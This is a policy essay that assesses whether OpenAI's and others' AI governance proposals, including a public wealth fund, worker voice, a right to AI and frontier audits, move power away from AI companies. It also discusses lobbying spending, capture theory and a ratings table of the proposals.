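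The result is weak evidence about whether the money worked. Committees that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million on Bores's behalf, over twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Lasher also had the support of the district's retiring representative and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chances rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote. The attacks may have made him better known.

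The campaign may have mattered more as a warning. According to Transformer, the committee seemed to be copying Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024 and so discouraged other politicians from opposing the industry. If ten of 50 legislators considering AI bills gave up because they couldn't afford an $8 million attack, the agenda would shrink by a fifth without any recorded defeats. Some evidence so far points against a strong effect. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act exactly a month after Bores lost, and Lasher promised not to take his cues from either of the big AI companies involved.

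### Anthropic's money and influence

More than $13 million of the spending for Bores came from Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of a network that Transformer describes as indirectly funded by Anthropic. Transformer has also reported that Anthropic's own donations can't be used to influence elections. The agenda criterion still applies to Anthropic, because a company that helps fund the network behind a legislator who favours regulation is trying to influence who writes the rules, even if the rules it wants would be stricter.

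Anthropic has been more favourable to binding rules than OpenAI, though it has also tried to soften them. In July 2024 it asked for major changes to SB 1047, including less enforcement before any harm had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. His letter was dated 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter opposing the bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before it became law. An endorsement at that stage can help a bill to pass, but it also gives a company more influence over the final text.

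### OpenAI changes its position

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Lehane wrote that AI-accelerated development of AI "demands more than voluntary commitments" (quoted in The Business Times, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). The company asked for testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting for the most advanced systems. The request also included "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to Stanciuc (2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). If a regulator could block deployment at such a gate, an outside body would have power over OpenAI's decisions.

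OpenAI also endorsed four California bills and said that it would keep supporting state legislation until Congress acted. This was a change from the position in the 2024 letter that the federal government should regulate frontier models. OpenAI said that it had not previously endorsed some of the bills but had reconsidered after a recent jump in capabilities. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reported that the company had previously lobbied against some of them. The difference matters for the agenda criterion because lobbying against a bill may remove it from the agenda, while declining to endorse it does not.

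OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the four bills. The governor signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, on the day of the announcement, so OpenAI's support came too late to affect the legislature's vote. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) explains that SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for recognising independent evaluators but doesn't itself require developers to hire them. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. The third bill, AB 1864, applies to companies that make or supply synthetic genes. The fourth, SB 1119, is closer to OpenAI's business because it would require independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots.

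Diario TI also notes that OpenAI's statement didn't name a federal bill, although the FRONTIER Act had been before Congress since July. A company can support mandatory rules in general and still oppose every particular one. The statement makes that harder, because if OpenAI fights a bill with independent assessments and incident reporting in 2027, the bill's sponsors can quote Lehane. How OpenAI treats the next bill that would cost it money will be much better evidence of its support for mandatory rules than the September announcement.

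### When moving power could do harm

Taking power from an AI company isn't always an improvement, because an outsider with a veto could slow down safety work. Suppose a company discovers that users can trick its model into explaining how to make a nerve agent, and writes a fix the same day. If every change to the model needed outside approval, and approval took ten days, users could exploit the weakness for ten more days. A better rule would require approval for releasing a model or removing a safeguard, but let the company add safeguards immediately.

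Another criterion is who gains the power. In *Welcome to the Machine*, Clyde Wayne Crews Jr. of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that government is a greater threat than private firms. Federal agencies already fund AI companies, use their products and sometimes shield them from liability. He expects OpenAI's industrial policy to tie government and these companies closer together through subsidies, standards boards and public-private partnerships, which tend to favour a few dominant firms. Smaller companies would struggle with the compliance work, and a future administration could use the same institutions to enforce its political views.

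The six criteria don't fully answer this objection, because they test whether a company loses power but not whether the new holder will use it well. A government agency that could secretly order changes to every large chatbot would pass the decision-rights test and might be more dangerous than the companies it controlled. Any proposal that passes therefore also needs to be checked for who can overrule the new holder, who can see what it does, and how people can remove the officials in charge. A regulator that publishes its reasons and answers to a court is much safer than an informal understanding between a president and six chief executives.

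Crews's objection is strongest against arrangements in which officials and companies decide together or share profits. It is weaker against a duty to publish test results, which gives officials no share in the company and helps outsiders criticise both the company and the officials. Crews would rely instead on insurance, contracts and competition, which can also shift power. If hospitals refused to buy uninsured AI systems, for example, an insurer could keep a model out of them by declining to cover it, without any new law. But an insurer has to know how risky the model is, and customers can punish only the failures they hear about. The markets Crews prefers would therefore still need a good deal of information that companies may not want to publish.

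### What capture theory predicts

Rules that companies help to write may serve those companies. The best-known version of this suspicion comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018). Stigler allowed that regulation may also be thrust upon an industry. Later writers called his account capture theory, although he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

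Stigler treated regulation as a product that governments supply and companies try to buy with campaign money, votes and jobs. Companies can seek subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules that weaken substitute products, or fixed prices. He expected them to prefer limits on new competitors to subsidies, which those competitors could usually claim too. Voters are poorly placed to resist such policies. If a rule cost each of 340 million Americans $3 and gave five companies about $200 million each, the companies would hire lobbyists and hardly any voter would notice.

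Stigler had limited evidence for his theory. He found that states set stricter limits on lorries where railway freight routes were shorter, and argued that railways wanted protection from lorries on short trips. But routes may also be shorter in densely populated states, where heavy lorries are more dangerous. Carrigan and Coglianese add that the theory did not fit later events well. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States removed many of the barriers protecting airlines and trucking firms, and environmental rules expanded despite industry opposition. Peltzman's later version of the theory is more plausible. It holds that regulators try to win support from several groups, so the largest companies get only part of what they want.

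Capture theory predicts that AI companies will favour rules they can shape, so OpenAI's support for regulation is not evidence that the rules would reduce its power. But a company's opposition doesn't prove that a rule is good, since companies also oppose badly designed laws. If critics count both support and opposition as signs of capture, no company behaviour could count against the theory. A rule therefore has to be judged by its content, which is why the rivals criterion is based on costs rather than motives.

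On that test, OpenAI's September position looks better than a simple theory of regulatory capture would predict. OpenAI wanted the rules to apply only to the few companies building the most powerful models, and not to restrict open models, which anyone can download. Critics close to the White House nevertheless told reporters that AI companies want rules that protect their dominance. Digital Watch's *AI industrial policy questions control over power, wealth and governance* raises the related worry that compliance costs and technical barriers will keep smaller competitors out.

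Nemitz suspects that exempting less powerful systems also suits OpenAI, because small companies could operate freely as long as they stayed away from the frontier. This is a real problem, but no rule could pass if we objected both to covering small companies, because that crushes them, and to exempting them, because that keeps them small. A proposal should instead be judged by how much it hinders a newcomer from crossing the threshold. If a newcomer must spend $1 billion to train a frontier model, $20 million of compliance adds 2%, so the price of computing power is by far the larger barrier. But if it had to wait two years for one of three licensed evaluators while established companies kept their models on sale, the rule itself would protect those companies.

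Stigler argued that preaching to regulators was useless because they would behave differently only if their political support changed. For AI, that could mean using public money to fund evaluators and consumer groups, so that legislators can get expert advice on a bill from people who don't depend on the companies it would regulate.

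## The criteria applied to the main proposals

Four of the 20 ideas in OpenAI's April paper come closest to changing who holds power over AI: the public wealth fund, worker voice, the right to AI, and audits of frontier models. Someone has drafted or implemented something stronger for each, and comparing them helps show what OpenAI's wording leaves open.

### A wealth fund built on gifts or on a tax

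As written, the proposal doesn't set the fund's size or require anyone to pay into it. If OpenAI gave it 1% of the company, the gift would be worth about $8.5 billion at the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, or $25 for each of roughly 340 million US residents. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each resident would get about $1 a year, and sending the money could cost more than that. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) gives a higher valuation for November, which would raise the payment to about $1.50.

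Even if the fund owned all of OpenAI, at its March valuation, it would pay only about $100 per person a year, which is too little to matter much. A payment of $1,000, which most households would notice, would require a fund of $8.5 trillion. Altman's suggestion of 5% from each of six AI companies came to about $800 billion, which implies that the six were worth about $16 trillion together. To pay $1,000, the fund would need a little over half of their combined value.

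A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders would take almost that much. According to its summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time tax of half their shares. The summary estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, enough to give everyone just over $1,000.

Under a compulsory transfer, no company has to wait for its rivals to give first. But the bill's threshold is harsh on a company that has only just reached it. A start-up worth $4 billion with sales of $199 million would owe nothing, and another $1 million in sales would cost its owners $2 billion. Some owners might deliberately keep sales below the threshold, or sell the start-up to a larger company that had already paid.

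Altman once proposed a gentler kind of compulsion, quoted in Noema, under which companies above a certain valuation would pay 2.5% of their market value into a fund every year in shares. If they issued new shares to do this, the fund would own about 22% of each company after ten years and more than half after 28.

How much power the shares give depends on whether they carry votes. Under the Sanders bill, a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it thought harmful. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says the government would also get seats on company boards. A fund with 5% of the votes could do much less. At OpenAI, even a large block of ordinary votes might achieve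 little, because the nonprofit foundation alone appoints the directors. The fund would probably need a veto written into the company's charter to have real influence there.

Non-voting shares have the advantage that officials can't use them to run the company. In 2025 the government bought about 9.9% of the chip maker Intel and took no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. But non-voting shares still create the conflict of interest that comes with any public stake. A 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026).

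The Sanders bill would extend this conflict to every voter. If the commission blocked a dangerous model and the fund lost 2% of its value as a result, everyone's next payment would fall by about $20. The commissioners might have to defend that loss to the public without being able to describe the danger in detail.

Neither a tax nor a voluntary stake is close to happening. Roll Call (2026) considered the Sanders bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that it had no official cosponsors. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge such a law as unconstitutional. Trump has said only that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune, relaying Semafor, reported that his commerce secretary favours a sovereign wealth fund for the shares, while his treasury secretary would use them to fund Trump Accounts,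 which are federal investment accounts for children.

### What protects Alaska's fund

Alaska's voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution. The amendment, which the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation reproduces in *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*, sets the minimum share of mineral revenue that the state must pay into the fund and allows the state to use the principal only for income-producing investments. A governor who is short of money can't stop the payments or spend the principal. Changing either rule would require approval by two-thirds of each house of the legislature and a majority of voters.

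The annual dividend has much weaker protection. In 2016 the governor vetoed almost half of it, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. The court relied on a clause against dedicating state revenue to particular purposes, according to the Alaska Department of Law. The 1976 amendment had created an exception to that clause, but the ruling, available on FindLaw, held that the exception didn't cover the dividends. The constitution therefore guarantees the fund but not the annual payment. The fund's accumulated earnings also lack the constitutional protection given to its principal. In March 2025 a senate committee introduced a resolution to extend that protection, with exceptions, to the whole fund (Alaska Legislature, 2025).

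Alaska's Permanent Fund also has far more money per person than any AI fund now under discussion. The Sanders summary puts its assets at over $89 billion, about $120,000 for each of roughly 740,000 residents, and its 2025 dividend at $1,000. A national fund would need about $41 trillion to hold as much per person.

The comparison depends on how long the fund would last as well as its size. In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke object that the fund in Altman's plan would eventually run out. They calculate that if the government sold a tenth of its $800 billion in shares each year, and the shares gained 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years and then have no shares left. They would prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, whose returns contribute more to the national budget than oil does.

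Congress could copy Alaska's rules on payments and principal in an ordinary statute, but a later Congress could repeal them. The federal government's current shareholdings have even less protection. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 announced deals, many of them structured in ways that analysts say have untested legal authority. The holdings also have no chief investment officer. The Intel stake alone rose to as much as $61 billion and then fell to roughly $41 billion.

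OpenAI could offer better protection than this without waiting for Congress. It could give shares to an independent trust whose deed barred OpenAI from taking them back, limited yearly spending and required the trustees to spread the money across many industries. Diversification would also partly answer Salvaggio's complaint that the fund would link social programmes to the AI industry's success. The gift would still be small unless other companies joined in.

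### Formal input and works councils

OpenAI wants to give workers "formal input into how AI is used at work". Suppose a call centre plans to use software that scores every customer call. Under a right to input, the staff could explain that the software marks down anyone who spends extra time with a confused customer, but the manager could still use it unchanged.

In Germany the manager might need the employees' consent. Employees in a workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, and the employer must get the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, either can go to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The committee's decision is binding. The software stays off until there is an agreement or a ruling, so the council passes the test of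 what happens if it does nothing.

This lets the council bargain. It could accept the software on condition that managers see scores only for whole teams, or that nobody loses a job over a score. Since 2021, a works council that has to assess an AI system has also been entitled to call in an expert at the employer's expense. This helps the council understand what it is being asked to approve, without which its right of consent would be of little use.

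The German right has limits, though. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The employer couldn't see what they typed, so it wasn't monitoring them. Works councils also can't veto most job cuts. They can require the employer to negotiate and can usually win compensation for the workers who leave, but the owner of a call centre can still halve its staff if AI makes that possible. Many German workplaces, especially small ones, have never elected a council.

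Recent evidence supports involving workers, but it doesn't show how much authority they need. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*, published in October 2025, cites research finding that AI models improve when the people who use them help develop them and check their results. It also cites findings that companies get more from AI investments where trust and worker autonomy are high. But those companies may have better managers, who would have chosen better software anyway.

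OpenAI's *AI at Work, Spring 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 5,060 people. Workers whose jobs faced a higher risk of automation were no more worried about losing them than most other workers, but they wanted more control over how their employer used AI. The survey measures demand for control, so it can't show whether control leads to better decisions. A more useful study would compare injuries, pay, output and staff turnover at similar workplaces that adopt the same software, some where workers have a right of consent and some where they have only a right to comment.

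American employers can't simply copy the German model. A company that set up and financed its own works council might break the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which forbids employers to dominate or support workers' organisations. A union contract is an easier route. In 2023 Hollywood writers won a contract term that prevents studios from requiring them to write with AI. Congress could also change the law, and Ramamurti's *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* describes a proposal that draws on the works councils.

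Either version of worker voice would mainly take power from OpenAI's customers. It would affect OpenAI indirectly if works councils refused software that scored individuals and OpenAI had to redesign its product. To limit its own power, OpenAI could offer its staff a say over the AI agents it uses internally, or a protected right to refuse work on a release they thought unsafe.

### Access to AI and ownership of computers

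OpenAI's "right to AI" would make affordable access and training as widely available as other essential infrastructure. It might not cover frontier models. In the passage Noema quotes, OpenAI writes that taking part in the AI economy "should not depend on access to the most powerful models", since safety may require controls on some of them.

A city could provide such access within days by buying subscriptions. At $20 a month, 10,000 subscriptions would cost $2.4 million a year. If the supplier then raised its price to $30, the city would have to find another $1.2 million a year or drop a third of its users. The supplier could also retire the model, change what it will answer or close accounts.

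Governments can also withdraw a service. The export directive of June 2026 barred non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, so a public library that relied on them would have had to turn some readers away.

Subsidies for access would also move money to AI companies. If the federal government paid $5 a month for each of 100 million people, the companies would receive $6 billion a year. Users might benefit greatly, but the companies would become richer and harder to replace.

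The alternative is for a public body to own the computers. SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI opposed, included CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups, researchers and community groups. Salvaggio sees the same idea in the right to AI and treats OpenAI's opposition as evidence against its sincerity. This inference goes a little too far, because OpenAI's letter against the bill gave other reasons. SB 53 later revived CalCompute, but it only set up a consortium to plan the cluster, and the planning depends on funding from the legislature.

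Suppose the city bought servers for $3 million and spent $1.5 million a year on staff, power and repairs. Over five years it would pay $10.5 million, compared with $12 million for the subscriptions. It could download and run an open-weight model, which no supplier could switch off. The city council could still close the service, but residents could vote the council out.

Ownership would be poor value if few people used the system. With 2,000 users, the subscriptions would cost only $2.4 million over five years. The city's model might also be weaker than a commercial one, its chips would age, and the city would still depend on a few manufacturers to replace them. Many towns would do better with a voucher that residents could spend with any supplier, plus a contract requiring a year's notice before the supplier withdrew a model or raised its price. Regional universities could share a public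 cluster for work that no company should be able to interrupt.

Hybrid Horizons' *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, by a university librarian, welcomes the mention in OpenAI's paper of libraries as places where people could use AI, but objects that it treats libraries only as distributors, with no part in governing AI systems or deciding disputes about where information came from. A stronger right to AI would let libraries negotiate together over price, privacy and withdrawal. A thousand library systems that could all switch suppliers would have much more bargaining power than a single system.

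### Do frontier audits protect incumbents?

OpenAI says that regulation shouldn't "entrench incumbents through regulatory capture", and its audit proposal covers only a narrow set of models. Hybrid Horizons suspects that such narrow rules suit the leading companies, because the rules describe a world in which those companies "remain central but politically tolerated".

The direct cost of audits is a weak reason to expect them to protect incumbents, because regulators could fund them by charging developers in proportion to revenue. Suppose two companies, with revenues of $40 billion and $600 million, each need a $10 million audit. A levy of 0.05% of revenue would raise $20.3 million, enough for both audits, and the smaller company would pay only $300,000.

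Delay is a more serious problem, because a newcomer has no older model to sell during an eight-week audit but still has to pay its staff. Regulators could reduce the harm by starting audits during training and giving priority to a company's first model. They would also need enough auditors, since priority does little for a newcomer when every auditor is busy.

An audit regime may also affect companies outside it. Hospitals and government agencies might start to insist on audited models, and a small developer exempt from the rule could then lose customers because it had no certificate. Such developers should at least be able to request an audit at a reasonable price. If auditors develop the standards only on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, the standards might also not fit other designs. For instance, a requirement to inspect a model's written reasoning would make little sense for a model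 that doesn't write any.

The reply that audits burden only the largest developers holds for most of the market, because companies that build on someone else's model would be exempt. Audits can even help newcomers. A hospital that has never heard of a company may trust an independent report on its model, but without audits it would probably choose a well-known company.

A narrow audit rule probably does little to protect incumbents unless regulators let queues form, in which case it protects them a good deal. The proposal is weaker on decision rights, because OpenAI doesn't say that a bad result would stop a release. Salvaggio notes that OpenAI wants national security agencies to help develop the standards, which could be a reason to keep results secret. In a stronger version, a regulator would assign the auditor, a model would stay unreleased until it passed, and the public would get a summary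 that left out only the dangerous details.

### The ratings

The table rates each proposal as written and each arrangement as it stood in early December 2026. "Pass" means that the proposal or arrangement moves power away from the company on that criterion or, in the last column, that it doesn't favour the company over its rivals.

| Proposal | Decision rights | Resources | Information | Permanence | Agenda | Rivals |
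|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | Fail: citizens get returns but no votes | Unclear: it has no stated size or payer | Fail: it adds no duty to disclose | Unclear: it depends on a law nobody has passed | Partial: legislatures could redesign it, but it starts after wealth has concentrated | Unclear: it depends on who pays in |
| Worker voice | Fail: employers listen and then decide | Fail: it transfers no money | Partial: staff may learn of plans earlier | Fail: an employer could stop asking | Partial: workers can raise problems with AI at work, but not with its development | Pass: all employers face the same expectation |
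| Right to AI | Fail: users don't set the terms | Fail: subsidies could enrich AI companies | Fail: using a model reveals little about its maker | Fail: the supplier can withdraw it | Fail: it offers access and leaves out ownership | Unclear: subsidies could favour one supplier |
| Frontier audits | Fail: auditors have no stated power to block | Fail: the cost to a large developer is tiny | Partial: auditors learn more, but the public may not | Unclear: it depends on future law | Partial: others could set standards, but only for a narrow set of models | Partial: small firms are exempt, but queues could hurt newcomers |
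| OpenAI grants | Fail: grantees can only advise | Fail: the sum is trivial for OpenAI | Partial: grantees produce research but get no right to company records | Partial: findings last, funding doesn't | Partial: grantees may criticise ideas from OpenAI's list | Pass: they cost rivals nothing |
| Evaluator arrangements | Fail: evaluators report and the company decides | Fail: they transfer no wealth | Partial: METR can contradict Anthropic, but OpenAI's assessors see less | Partial: access can end, published findings remain | Partial: evaluators choose some questions within agreed limits | Pass: each company binds only itself |
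| The Accord | Fail: no outsider can stop a release | Fail: it transfers no wealth | Partial: auditors report to boards, not to the public | Fail: companies can leave without a legal penalty | Fail: the signatories develop the standards | Unclear: the standards could suit the six signatories |

Every proposal fails on decision rights. This rating is the least open to dispute, because none of the texts gives an outsider the power to refuse. Several other ratings depend on what the assessor values or whom they trust.

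The wealth fund is the clearest example. Noema points out that the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of equities, and regards broader ownership as the way to close the gap. Someone who agrees could give the fund a partial pass on the resources criterion for its purpose alone. Hybrid Horizons objects that the paper considers how to share the gains but hardly mentions who owns the source of them. The size of the payment also matters, because $1,000 a year won't free many people to turn down a bad job, while $20,000 would give them real independence from an employer even if they had no vote on AI.

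Judges could also disagree about the right to AI. Data Leverage argues that people who understand AI choose products more carefully and make better use of the data they produce. If millions of informed customers could switch suppliers easily, access would give them some influence over what companies build, and the failing grade on decision rights would matter less. If switching were difficult, access would mostly make them more dependent on their current supplier.

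A reader who trusts METR's judgement as an evaluator might give Anthropic's arrangement a full pass for information. Someone who wants to check the evidence herself would give it only a partial pass because of the redactions in METR's November assessment. Readers might also disagree about how audits affect rivals. An economist worried about competition might fail any rule that could delay a newcomer by eight weeks, while someone who thinks a single frontier model could cause a catastrophe would accept a much longer delay.
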